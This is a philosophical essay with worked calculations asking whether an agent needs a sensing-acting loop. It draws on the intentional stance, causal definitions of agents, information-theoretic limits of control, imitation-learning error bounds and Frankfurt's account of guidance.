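For Daniel Dennett, whether a system is a decision-maker depends on how people can best predict it. People take the physical stance when they predict a system from the laws of physics and what it is made of, and the intentional stance when they treat it as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern what it does. The 2014 paper *Contextual emergence of intentionality* quotes Dennett on a chess-playing computer. He thinks doubts about whether it really has beliefs and desires are misplaced, because under his definition he claims only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it.

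The intentional stance works for the floodgate machine. Someone who knows the machine's goal is to minimise damage and knows its sensor reading can predict, without looking at its code, that it will open the gate. The prediction is just as useful if the machine never takes another reading, so the stance doesn't require a loop.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the comparison between stances mathematical. They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it optimises. Each description gives some probability to what the system actually did, and Bayes' rule turns these into a probability that the system is an agent:

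P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Here x is the sequence of inputs and y is the sequence of outputs. M_g(y | x) is the probability of those outputs averaged over all the goals an agent might have, weighted by plausibility. M_d(y | x) is the same average over all the mappings a device might follow. The formula holds when the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device before anyone observes it.

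### Paths through a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses its next move based only on its last move and what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rules for choosing moves. Described as an agent, the triangle tries to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. The method averages over all possible error rates.

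The table shows how badly each description predicted five of the paths. The scores are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score is better.

| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
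| Heading for one balloon, then going to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

For the magenta balloon, the unrounded difference between the scores is 6.85, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon also counts as agent-like, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. The result for the triangle that switched balloons depends on allowing agents to change their goals. If each agent must keep one goal, the agent description's score rises to 92.1 and the device description does better.

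Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle follow the walls. The method classified it as a device, since a rule for turning at walls is enough to predict its path, though one might say that it wants to avoid the walls. Neither avoiding walls nor running in circles was among the four goals on the list, and the method can find only goals that the observer has thought of. The experimenters also chose the triangle's moves, so the results show how the method sorts paths, but not whether the system that produced a path had a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

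The same formula works for a single move, but the answer is not very informative. The device description gives each of the four possible first moves a probability of 1/4. If a goal has only one best first move, the agent description gives that move a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4), or 67%, after a move that is best for all four goals, and (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/4), or 40%, after a move that is best for none of them.

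More moves provide more evidence, but the moves don't have to come from a loop. An observer could put the system in a thousand unrelated mazes and record one move in each. A loop is a convenient way to collect many observations of the same system, but that doesn't make it part of what an agent is.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a related measure that gives a score for one decision. Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. They compare how well two models predict the mouse. The average log probability is −0.50 if they model it as seeking cheese with some errors, and −0.69 if they model it as choosing at random, so its goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two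 options. Ten such choices could score up to 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, so a low maximum for one decision doesn't mean that the mouse has only a little agency. (A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its results are just as unlikely to be an accident.)

### A network that plays Go

AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, used a neural network called a policy network, which takes in a board position and returns probabilities for the next move. AlphaGo normally combined this network with a search through possible continuations, but the network can play at a high level without the search.

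Orseau and colleagues argue that there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a go-playing network, although it is entirely reactive. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because both descriptions are short. One can say that it turns on the heating below a certain temperature, or that it tries to keep the room close to that temperature.

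Loop definitions give the opposite ranking, because the thermostat has a sensing-acting loop and the network on its own does not. The network's moves affect the positions it sees next during a game, but the argument is about its whole mapping from positions to moves. It would therefore apply equally well if someone used the network for one move and then deleted it.

Orseau and colleagues argued this informally and did not calculate a probability for the network. The short description of the network as wanting to win is also incomplete, because it helps to predict moves only if one can work out which moves are good, which takes skill at Go or a lot of computation.

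One way to assign prior probabilities is to favour mappings that a short computer program can produce, however long the program takes to run. A short program could describe the network's play, at least roughly, by combining the rules of Go with a general planning method, so the agent description would be shorter only by about the length of that method. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising slow programs. But their agent descriptions don't count the computation needed for planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest making goals less probable.

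Whether the network counts as an agent therefore depends on the observer's resources. Someone watching a game will find it useful to suppose that the network wants to win. That assumption is less useful to an engineer who can run the network and needs to know exactly which mistakes it will make.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system has at least one interpretation, possibly trivial, as pursuing a goal in light of its beliefs. They study systems that behave "as if" they were agents, and leave open whether a true agent needs something more. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with beliefs and goals, instead of comparing how well two descriptions predict the system.

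Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure is objective, because it shows only how well a model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or later. Similarly, a record of strong moves at Go might fit a desire to win, to win by a wide margin or to play as experts do. This may not matter if the only question is whether it is useful to call a system an agent. But anyone who thinks that the floodgate machine really acted, whether or not it is useful to say so, needs a definition that depends more on the machine.

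### A mouse that would have gone the other way

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it knew that its customers responded differently to price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

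Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

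If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. It should try to go right. The table shows what happens if the world changes.

| Probability of going where it intends | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the cheese is usually on the left instead, a mouse that knows this will try to go left. It will also try to go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it tries. The mouse is an agent on this definition because it changes its rule in these ways.

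Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into experiments that can also identify what the mouse is trying to achieve. The experimenter changes one feature of the world at a time and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to where the cheese is, which shows that it had been adapting because of the effects its choice could have. They prove that the method correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

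The definition depends on what the mouse would have done in other circumstances, so the mouse can meet it with a single move, without noticing whether it got the cheese. The floodgate machine meets the same standard if it would have left the gate shut on learning that opening it would send the water into the town.

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the method of Orseau and colleagues. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as going left or right, a mechanical description is already so short that describing the system by a goal can't be shorter. The calculation for the triangle's first move shows a similar problem, since no single move could raise the probability that the triangle is an agent above 67%. The causal definition makes the mouse easier to classify, because even a very simple rule can change when the world does.

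They also object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and may therefore classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because it happens to be ideal for reducing the flow. This objection seems weaker, because the method compares the goal with a mechanical description, and the mechanical description "it stays where it is" predicts the rock very well. But the method does leave something out, since a record of behaviour in one set of circumstances may not show whether the system was responding to the consequences of its actions or just happened to do the right thing.

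### Thermostats and the people who make them

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent because, although it repeatedly senses and acts, it never revises its rule. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is too cold, making the room colder. The sphex wasp that keeps dragging back its caterpillar has the same limitation. On this definition, a loop of sensing and acting isn't sufficient for agency, and a system that acts only once can be an agent.

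However, if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooling machine, they would probably have made the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning policies the same way. A frozen policy generally does not adapt when the effects of its actions change, so by itself it is not an agent. But training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the policy and its training process together are an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

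Counting the creation process as part of the system makes the definition of an agent very easy to meet. A hammer and its makers together meet it, because the makers would have given the hammer a different shape if nails worked differently. But the makers would meet it without the hammer, and it is hard to see what the hammer adds. Reinforcement learning is a better case for treating the larger system as an agent, because the training algorithm can adapt the policy without anyone redesigning it.

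The creation process does not need a loop either. Reinforcement learning requires trial and error, but a designer who reads that the new machine cools the room instead of heating it can reverse the thermostat's rule without testing anything.

### Learning by trial and being told

The mouse can adapt only if it finds out that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it could learn from repeated trials, in which the experimenter puts it in the same grid many times and it adjusts its rule based on what happened before. The mouse can adapt to a change in the cheese's usual position only if the change lasts through all these trials, because a change that lasts for only one trial gives it no time to respond. The experimenter would need infinitely many trials to measure the mouse's final rule exactly.

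On this account, the mouse's single move comes at the end of a long loop of acting and observing the results. Kenton and colleagues show how to leave the loop out of the picture in an example with a bandit problem, the kind with a row of slot machines. They first draw two rounds, where the learner's policy in the second round depends on which machine it chose in the first and what it won. They then remove the details of the first round and merge the two rounds. The final diagram shows one decision and one reward, but only because it combines many decisions and rewards. (It also identifies the bandit learner as an agent, although Butlin says that such learners generally aren't.)

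According to the history claim, a loop must have shaped the system. A defender of this claim can accept the mouse example because a mouse that learned by trial and error was shaped by such a loop.

A system can also learn that the world has changed by being told, without trial and error. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person about such a change. A mouse that understood a sign saying "the cheese is now on the left" could go left on its first try. Likewise, the operators of the floodgate machine could include a warning in its one input that the gate's controls are reversed, so that the command to open will shut it. The machine would take this into account in its simulations and send the opposite command.

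To use such a warning, a system needs some understanding of how its actions lead to results. Richens and Everitt consider a system that knows how its environment has changed and chooses the best policy for each change. They prove that if it can do this for a large enough set of changes, its choices are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its utility. They conclude that the system must have learned such a model. But the proof only reconstructs the model from the policies, so it would hold equally well if a programmer had written the model in. The theorem also covers only tasks where the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classification, so it doesn't apply directly to the mouse.

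*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for systems whose actions do affect their environment. These systems have policies that take a goal as an input, so the same policy can respond to a new instruction without further training. For example, a maintenance robot might be told either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. If a policy is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, one can recover an approximate model of how the environment works from the policy's choices, regardless of how the system was trained.

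This guarantee does not extend to a policy that aims only at the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues show that no one can recover a useful model from such a policy's choices, even if the policy is optimal. The choices show which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. A system can therefore make a good single choice without having the kind of model that would help it use news about a change. The floodgate machine is different because it works out what the water will do over many hours.

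A system can meet Kenton and colleagues' definition without learning from its own trials, provided that it already has a suitable model and someone tells it what has changed. Butlin's pure planner, whose programmer supplied its model of the environment, could meet the definition this way. Someone who thinks the loop is necessary might reply that the programmer learned about the world by acting in it. That is probably true, but people who write compilers learned about the world that way too, so this requirement would exclude few systems.

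Allowing the system to be told creates a different problem, because a message is just another input. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in a causal model into ordinary ones and "mechanisms", which determine how the ordinary ones depend on each other, without defining the difference. A mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice. If the modeller labels the cheese's position a mechanism, Kenton and colleagues' method identifies an agent. If the modeller treats it as an ordinary observation, the method finds none, although the mouse does the same thing. (The method's results depend on the choice of variables in other ways too.)

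A thermostat with a switch for heating or cooling may or may not be an agent, depending on how the switch's position is classified. When someone flips the switch to cooling, the equipment cools the room instead of heating it, and the thermostat correctly starts turning the equipment on when the room is too warm. If the switch's position counts as information about the effects of the thermostat's actions, the thermostat has adapted its policy and is an agent, but if it counts as an ordinary input, the thermostat has followed a single policy all along.

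The number of changes that a system can handle seems a better guide than the label. The thermostat can respond only to the one change its designer anticipated. A person told that the controls are reversed, that the gate opens only halfway or that the town has been evacuated can work out what to do, and so could a floodgate machine with a good enough model. This distinction doesn't depend on a loop, but it is a matter of degree, and Kenton and colleagues' definition sets no minimum number of changes.

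### Frozen policies and the word "agent"

Kenton and colleagues disagree with Butlin about frozen policies. Suppose engineers freeze the Q-learner that learned to pass up a reward of 1 and wait for a reward of 10, and then reduce the later reward to 0.5. It will keep waiting, although it would now do better to take the 1. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that the frozen policy by itself is not an agent. Butlin considers it still an agent because the right kind of learning explains why it waits.

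Butlin agrees with Kenton and colleagues that the learner could have changed its policy during training and can't now that the policy is frozen. Butlin counts the frozen policy as an agent because of its training history, while Kenton and colleagues count the larger system that includes the training as the agent. Kenton and colleagues' definition is more useful than Butlin's for predicting what a policy will do when its surroundings change.

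The two accounts also differ on supervised learning. Training would produce a different image classifier if the correct labels changed, so the classifier and its training process together seem to meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. Butlin does not count image classifiers such as AlexNet as agents.

Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely call any trained policy an "agent", but this is poor evidence that it is one. Russell and Norvig's textbook was already using the term in its 1995 edition, so researchers did not choose it because of what modern neural networks do. A network trained by reinforcement learning might plan ahead towards a goal, or it might have learned a large collection of reactions to particular situations. If "agent" implies planning and goals, anyone who calls the network an agent is assuming the answer to a question that nobody has yet investigated.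 The word "policy" describes what the network does without that assumption.

There are some fairly weak reasons to expect reinforcement learning to produce planning more often than other kinds of training. Engineers use it for tasks that seem to need planning, such as controlling robots, and a policy's current behaviour affects what it will learn from next. People and other animals also seem to learn in a similar way. But a network trained only to predict text might learn to plan too.

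This argument counts against Butlin's inference of agency from the training method, but it does not support the view that an agent needs a loop. A frozen network that searched through possible actions for one that would achieve its goal could reasonably be called an agent, even if someone used it only once. Finding out whether a network does this requires examining how it works.

A policy is a rule, and it does nothing while it is just stored on a disk. One could therefore say that only a running system, with its inputs and outputs connected to something, can be an agent. The floodgate machine would still qualify, because its operators connected it to a gate and ran it once.

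## What feedback adds to a system that acts

The floodgate machine opens its gate but receives no feedback about what the water did. People who deny that it is an agent think feedback helps determine whether a system is an agent. Those who accept it as an agent can agree that feedback is useful, but think it affects only how well a system performs.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) takes a position close to the second one. It calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, such as hitting a target. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its orderly movement has no final condition that it moves towards. The paper divides purposeful behaviour into feedback behaviour, in which signals from the goal keep correcting the movement, and non-feedback behaviour, in which no signal from the goal changes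 the movement once it has begun. A snake's strike at a frog is non-feedback behaviour, because the strike is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

The essay grew out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. An ordinary shell cannot change course after firing, so the gunners have to do all their sensing before they fire.

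Rosenblueth and colleagues also wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" negative feedback, which seems to contradict the snake example. They reasoned that some signals from the goal are necessary at some time. The snake meets this requirement because it sees the frog before it strikes. The requirement is therefore weaker than the claim that a system must sense the effects of its actions. They also mention a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object although the machine cannot detect light. Presumably the person who aimed it received the signals.

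They were classifying behaviour and did not say what an agent is, but they did say that continuous feedback is more effective, particularly when the goal moves.

### Keeping a boat beside a buoy

A simple calculation shows how much more effective feedback can be. Suppose a boat has to stay beside a buoy while gusts of wind push it back and forth along a line. Its distance from the buoy in metres after t minutes is x(t), and

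x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here u(t) is how far the engine moves the boat during the next minute, and w(t) is how far the wind moves it. The gusts are independent and average 0, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The boat starts at the buoy.

If the crew must fix every engine command in advance, they can do no better than leave the engine off, since each gust is as likely to push one way as the other. After 100 minutes, the boat's position is the sum of 100 gusts. The variances of independent gusts add up, so the position has a variance of 100, and the boat is typically about 10 metres from the buoy. If the crew can measure the distance every minute and cancel it, they set u(t) = −x(t), and the equation becomes x(t+1) = w(t). The variance then stays at 1 however long they continue. With no wind, the boat stays at the buoy under either method.

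After one minute, the two methods also give the same variance, because only one gust has had time to act. Similarly, little can change during the snake's fast strike.

Even over 100 minutes, one correction can be enough if only the boat's final position matters. The crew could let the boat drift for 99 minutes, measure its distance from the buoy once and drive back to it, and the final variance would again be 1. A program that did this would be a single-pass system. It would fail if the boat had to stay near the buoy throughout, or if the engine could not cover 10 metres in a minute.

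Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose the crew always move the boat towards the buoy by 2.5 times its distance from it. If it starts 1 metre away on a windless day, it will go to 1.5 metres on the other side, then 2.25 metres on the first side, then 3.38 metres on the other. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same pattern in people with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a person lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

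The overcorrecting boat meets the loop requirement because it repeatedly senses and uses what it senses to act. A boat that follows a fixed plan does not meet the requirement, but it performs better. Having a loop is therefore different from performing well, although it often helps.

### What one reading is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much sensing can help. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin known to show heads has an entropy of 0. Their result is

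ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

A controller that senses a system's state X before choosing its action C can remove more entropy from the system than it could without sensing. Each bit of information its reading reveals about the state lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy. This limit can be written as ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C), where ΔH_closed is the entropy removed with sensing, ΔH_open is the most the controller could remove without sensing, and I(X; C) is the mutual information, which measures how much the reading reveals about the state.

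For example, a controller has to make sure that a switch is down, and the switch is equally likely to be up or down at the start. The controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If it cannot sense the switch's position, the switch has a 50% chance of being down whatever the controller does. If it can sense the position once, it flips the switch only if it is up, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty. The table shows what happens if the sensor is sometimes wrong.

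| Chance that the sensor is wrong | Information in the reading (bits) | Chance that the switch ends up down | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The controller needs the information only because its actions are limited. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller would not need to sense anything if it had an action that forced the system into the same state from any starting point. A spring that pulls a door shut does this, since the door ends up closed whether it started open or closed.

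Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH_open as the most uncertainty that any fixed action could remove from *any* starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Action A moves a marble from cup 1 or 2 into cup 1 and leaves cups 3 and 4 alone. Action B moves a marble from cup 3 or 4 into cup 1, but moves one from cup 1 to cup 3 and one from cup 2 to cup 4. Either action alone reduces the uncertainty to 1.5 bits. If a one-bit reading shows which pair of cups holds the marble, the controller can choose the action that puts it in cup 1 every time. One bit of information then raises the reduction from 0.5 bits to 2. This does not break the limit, because once the controller knows that the marble is in the first pair, action A removes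 a full bit. ΔH_open is therefore 1 bit, not 0.5, and adding the one-bit reading gives a limit of 2 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd call the switch's controller "closed-loop" because its action depends on what it senses, although it is a single-pass system. The floodgate machine is closed-loop in the same sense. So when engineers find that closed-loop control beats open-loop control, they may have found only that sensing before acting helps. Even someone who thinks an agent can decide just once would accept that.

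Repeating the cycle also lets a system correct for changes that happen after its first check, which only addresses uncertainty about the initial state. Suppose vibration has a 10% chance of moving the switch to its other position every minute. If the controller checks the switch once and puts it down, the chance that it is still down is 90% after one minute and 55% after ten. If the controller checks and corrects it every minute, the chance never falls below 90%. A second check adds nothing if the sensor is perfect and nothing can move the switch.

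Touchette and Lloyd proved their limit for a single reading and a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, a 2019 paper, describes the multi-step version as very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. So the theorem is better evidence about sensing before acting than about repeating the cycle.

Touchette and Lloyd do give an example in which repetition is needed even without outside disturbances. They consider a chaotic system, in which small differences grow at each step:

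xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

In the simulation, r is normally 3.7825, and the controller tries to keep x near 0.7355 by making small changes to r whenever x comes close to that value. It held x there from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned as soon as the controller was switched off. A plan fixed in advance would work only if someone knew the starting value exactly. If errors doubled at every step, for instance, an error of one millionth would grow to more than a tenth in 17 steps. A controller of such a system has to keep taking in information just to stop its uncertainty from growing.

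### A copied policy meets its own mistakes

Unlike the boat's crew, who know the right rule, many systems have to learn theirs. One common method, imitation learning, is supervised learning with an expert's recorded actions as the labels. Supervised learning treats inputs as independent of each other, but a policy that steers a car affects its own later inputs. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the policy may receive a view that the expert never saw, and the recordings will not show how to get back.

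Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Suppose a learned policy acts for T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be how often it differs from the expert in the situations that the expert gets into. The policy's expected total cost is then at most T²ε more than the expert's. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the highest total cost possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the policy would make Tε = 1 mistake on average.

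*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the bound grows with the square of the task's length. If the policy never recovers from its first mistake, a first mistake at step t ruins that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. With a 1% error rate, the policy loses an average of 0.53 steps in a 10-step task and 1.97 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. In a 100-step task it loses about 37 steps, which is well below the bound of 100 but far more than the 1 it would lose if each mistake ruined only its own step.

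Mistakes can also accumulate when recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to rely on its own previous answer. At an error rate of 1%, their formula for this example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. The same program would make one mistake on average if it were always given the correct previous item, so putting it in a loop makes it much less accurate without changing the program itself.

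To reduce the problem, Ross and colleagues train the policy in the situations that it creates for itself. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has four steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and engineers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
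4. Engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on all of them, and return to step 2.

The bound for a policy that has an error rate of ε in its *own* situations is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If u = 1, the extra cost over 100 steps at an error rate of 1% is at most 1. If the expert needs up to ten steps to recover from a mistake, the extra cost is at most 10. If the car can drive off a cliff, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than before.

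The improvement therefore depends on recoverable mistakes, an expert who can label new situations, and enough rounds of training, roughly in proportion to uT. The policy also has to reach the same 1% error rate in the situations it gets into, which may be harder than reaching it in the expert's. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game *Super Tux Kart* and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that there are tasks on which no method of questioning the expert during training can improve on plain imitation.

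These results bear on Butlin's claim that a supervised copy of an agent is not itself an agent, even if it behaves exactly like the original. Real copies make mistakes, and then their different histories can matter, because the copy may not have learned what to do in situations the original never encountered. DAgger can fix much of this, but the policy still learns only to match the expert's labels and has no reward to pursue. It therefore probably fails Butlin's condition about instrumental value, even though a loop shaped its training. The error bounds depend on whether training covered the right situations, and a policy can be reliable in a loop without having learned to value what its actions make possible.

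### The driver who does nothing

Some philosophers think control is part of what an action is, regardless of how it affects performance. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci defends this view against causal theories, which say that being caused by the right desire, belief or intention makes a movement an intentional action. He discusses Donald Davidson's case of a climber who is holding another person on a rope and intends to let go. The intention makes the climber so nervous that his grip loosens. His intention causes the movement he intended, but he does not let go intentionally. Di Nucci thinks the case is a problem for causal theories because the climber has lost control.

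Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action if the person guides it as it occurs, whatever caused it. On this account, behaviour is purposive if something would correct it if other forces interfered, and it is also an action when the person does the guiding. Pupils widen when the light fades, but Carter explains that for Frankfurt this is not an action, because the person does not guide it. Guidance is not limited to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frankfurt's example of a spider that directly controls its legs as it walks across a table.

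Frankfurt thought a person can guide something without making any corrections. He imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively.

Alfred Mele objects that this example still needs a causal theory, because the driver coasts only as a result of wanting or intending to. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home and have no reason to interfere with the coasting. If Mele is right, the intention may be what makes the coasting an action, a role Frankfurt gave to guidance, and a system that cannot correct its behaviour might still act. Di Nucci's reply shows that the driver does not need a specific intention to coast, but it is less clear that the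 driver could guide the car with no goal at all.

We have good reason to accept that a capacity for correction is enough for control, even when it goes unused. Suppose two drivers, one awake and one asleep, coast down the same hill on a calm day. Neither makes a correction and their cars follow the same path, but only the driver who is awake is in control. If control required actual corrections, a driver would lose it whenever the car needed none.

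But a driver who is awake has to keep watching the road to be ready to intervene, even while making no corrections. A single-pass system that has stopped cannot notice that anything has gone wrong. The coasting example therefore supports a weaker loop requirement, that an agent must monitor what it is doing and be able to change it, even if it never does.

Read strictly, even this weaker requirement excludes the snake's strike, because the snake can't correct the strike once it has begun and so doesn't guide it. Fast human movements, such as a boxer's quickest punches, may raise the same problem. A defender of Frankfurt could apply the test to a longer stretch of behaviour, in which the snake turns towards the frog, waits, strikes, and can strike again if it misses. That seems reasonable, but it means an action can include a part the agent can't correct, and the defender then has to say how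 large that part can be.

Whether anything corrects the floodgate's movement while it is happening depends on a minor detail of the machine's construction. A motor that measures how far the gate has moved and pushes harder when it sticks makes such corrections, while one that just runs for thirty seconds does not. Frankfurt might say that even in the first case only the motor guides the gate, as a reflex guides the pupil. But his account does not settle which corrections belong to the machine as a whole, because he starts with something already accepted as an agent and asks which of its movements are actions. His account is therefore more useful for judging what a driver or a spider does than for deciding whether a new kind of machine is an agent.

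### From better performance to agency

The calculations about boats, switches and imitation show that feedback is often necessary for success. Concluding that it is necessary for agency requires another premise, such as the claim in *Feedback is central to agency* that agents reach their targets in a wide variety of environments. Any conclusion about agency based on the gains language models make when given feedback would require the same premise.

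However, judging agency by reliability gives different results from requiring a loop. A snake's strike may be reliable without any correction, and the overcorrecting boat is unreliable because of its corrections. Someone who uses reliability as the test should count a single-pass system as an agent if its task is short enough, or its information good enough, for it to act reliably.

Feedback also comes in degrees. Touchette and Lloyd treat open-loop control as a special case of closed-loop control in which the controller ignores what it could sense. If the sensor on the switch is wrong 50% of the time, it provides no information, and if it is wrong 49% of the time, it provides about 0.0003 bits. It would be odd if such a small improvement turned a non-agent into an agent. Someone who thinks agency requires a loop could set a higher threshold, but the mathematics doesn't determine where it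 should be.

The defender has a better argument that does not depend on performance. On a windless day, the boat that follows a fixed plan and the boat that corrects its position both stay beside the buoy, but only the second would have come back if something had moved it. Frankfurt's sleeping and waking drivers illustrate the same difference. The floodgate machine, however, would also have behaved differently in other circumstances, because it would have kept the gate shut if its simulations had shown less danger to the town. It can respond to what it foresees but not to what happens afterwards. Anyone who thinks that only responding to what happens afterwards makes a system an agent has to explain why foresight is not enough.

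## Whether planning can happen inside a single pass

The floodgate machine can act on predictions because its programmer gave it a simulation of the river. Programmers usually don't write one into a neural network. Engineers decide how the network's parts connect, and training sets its weights. Researchers can look inside the network and change what they find to test whether it can, in a single run, choose an output for the sake of what comes later.

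### Steps without a loop

Each layer of a deep network works on the results of the layers before it, so the layers can carry out successive steps of a calculation. A three-layer network, for example, could carry out three rounds of Newton's method for square roots, one in each layer. A calculator can repeat the method as often as needed, but the network can take only as many steps as it has layers.

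Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced two such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which then helped produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model took both steps in one forward pass, which also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

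As with the calculator, nothing outside the model changed between the steps. This kind of iteration can compute what follows from the input and the weights, but it can't reveal the output's later effects.

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. Trying an option may take computing time, but it doesn't affect how good the other options are, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, can follow only one path through the world, so each action counts and may change which actions are possible next.

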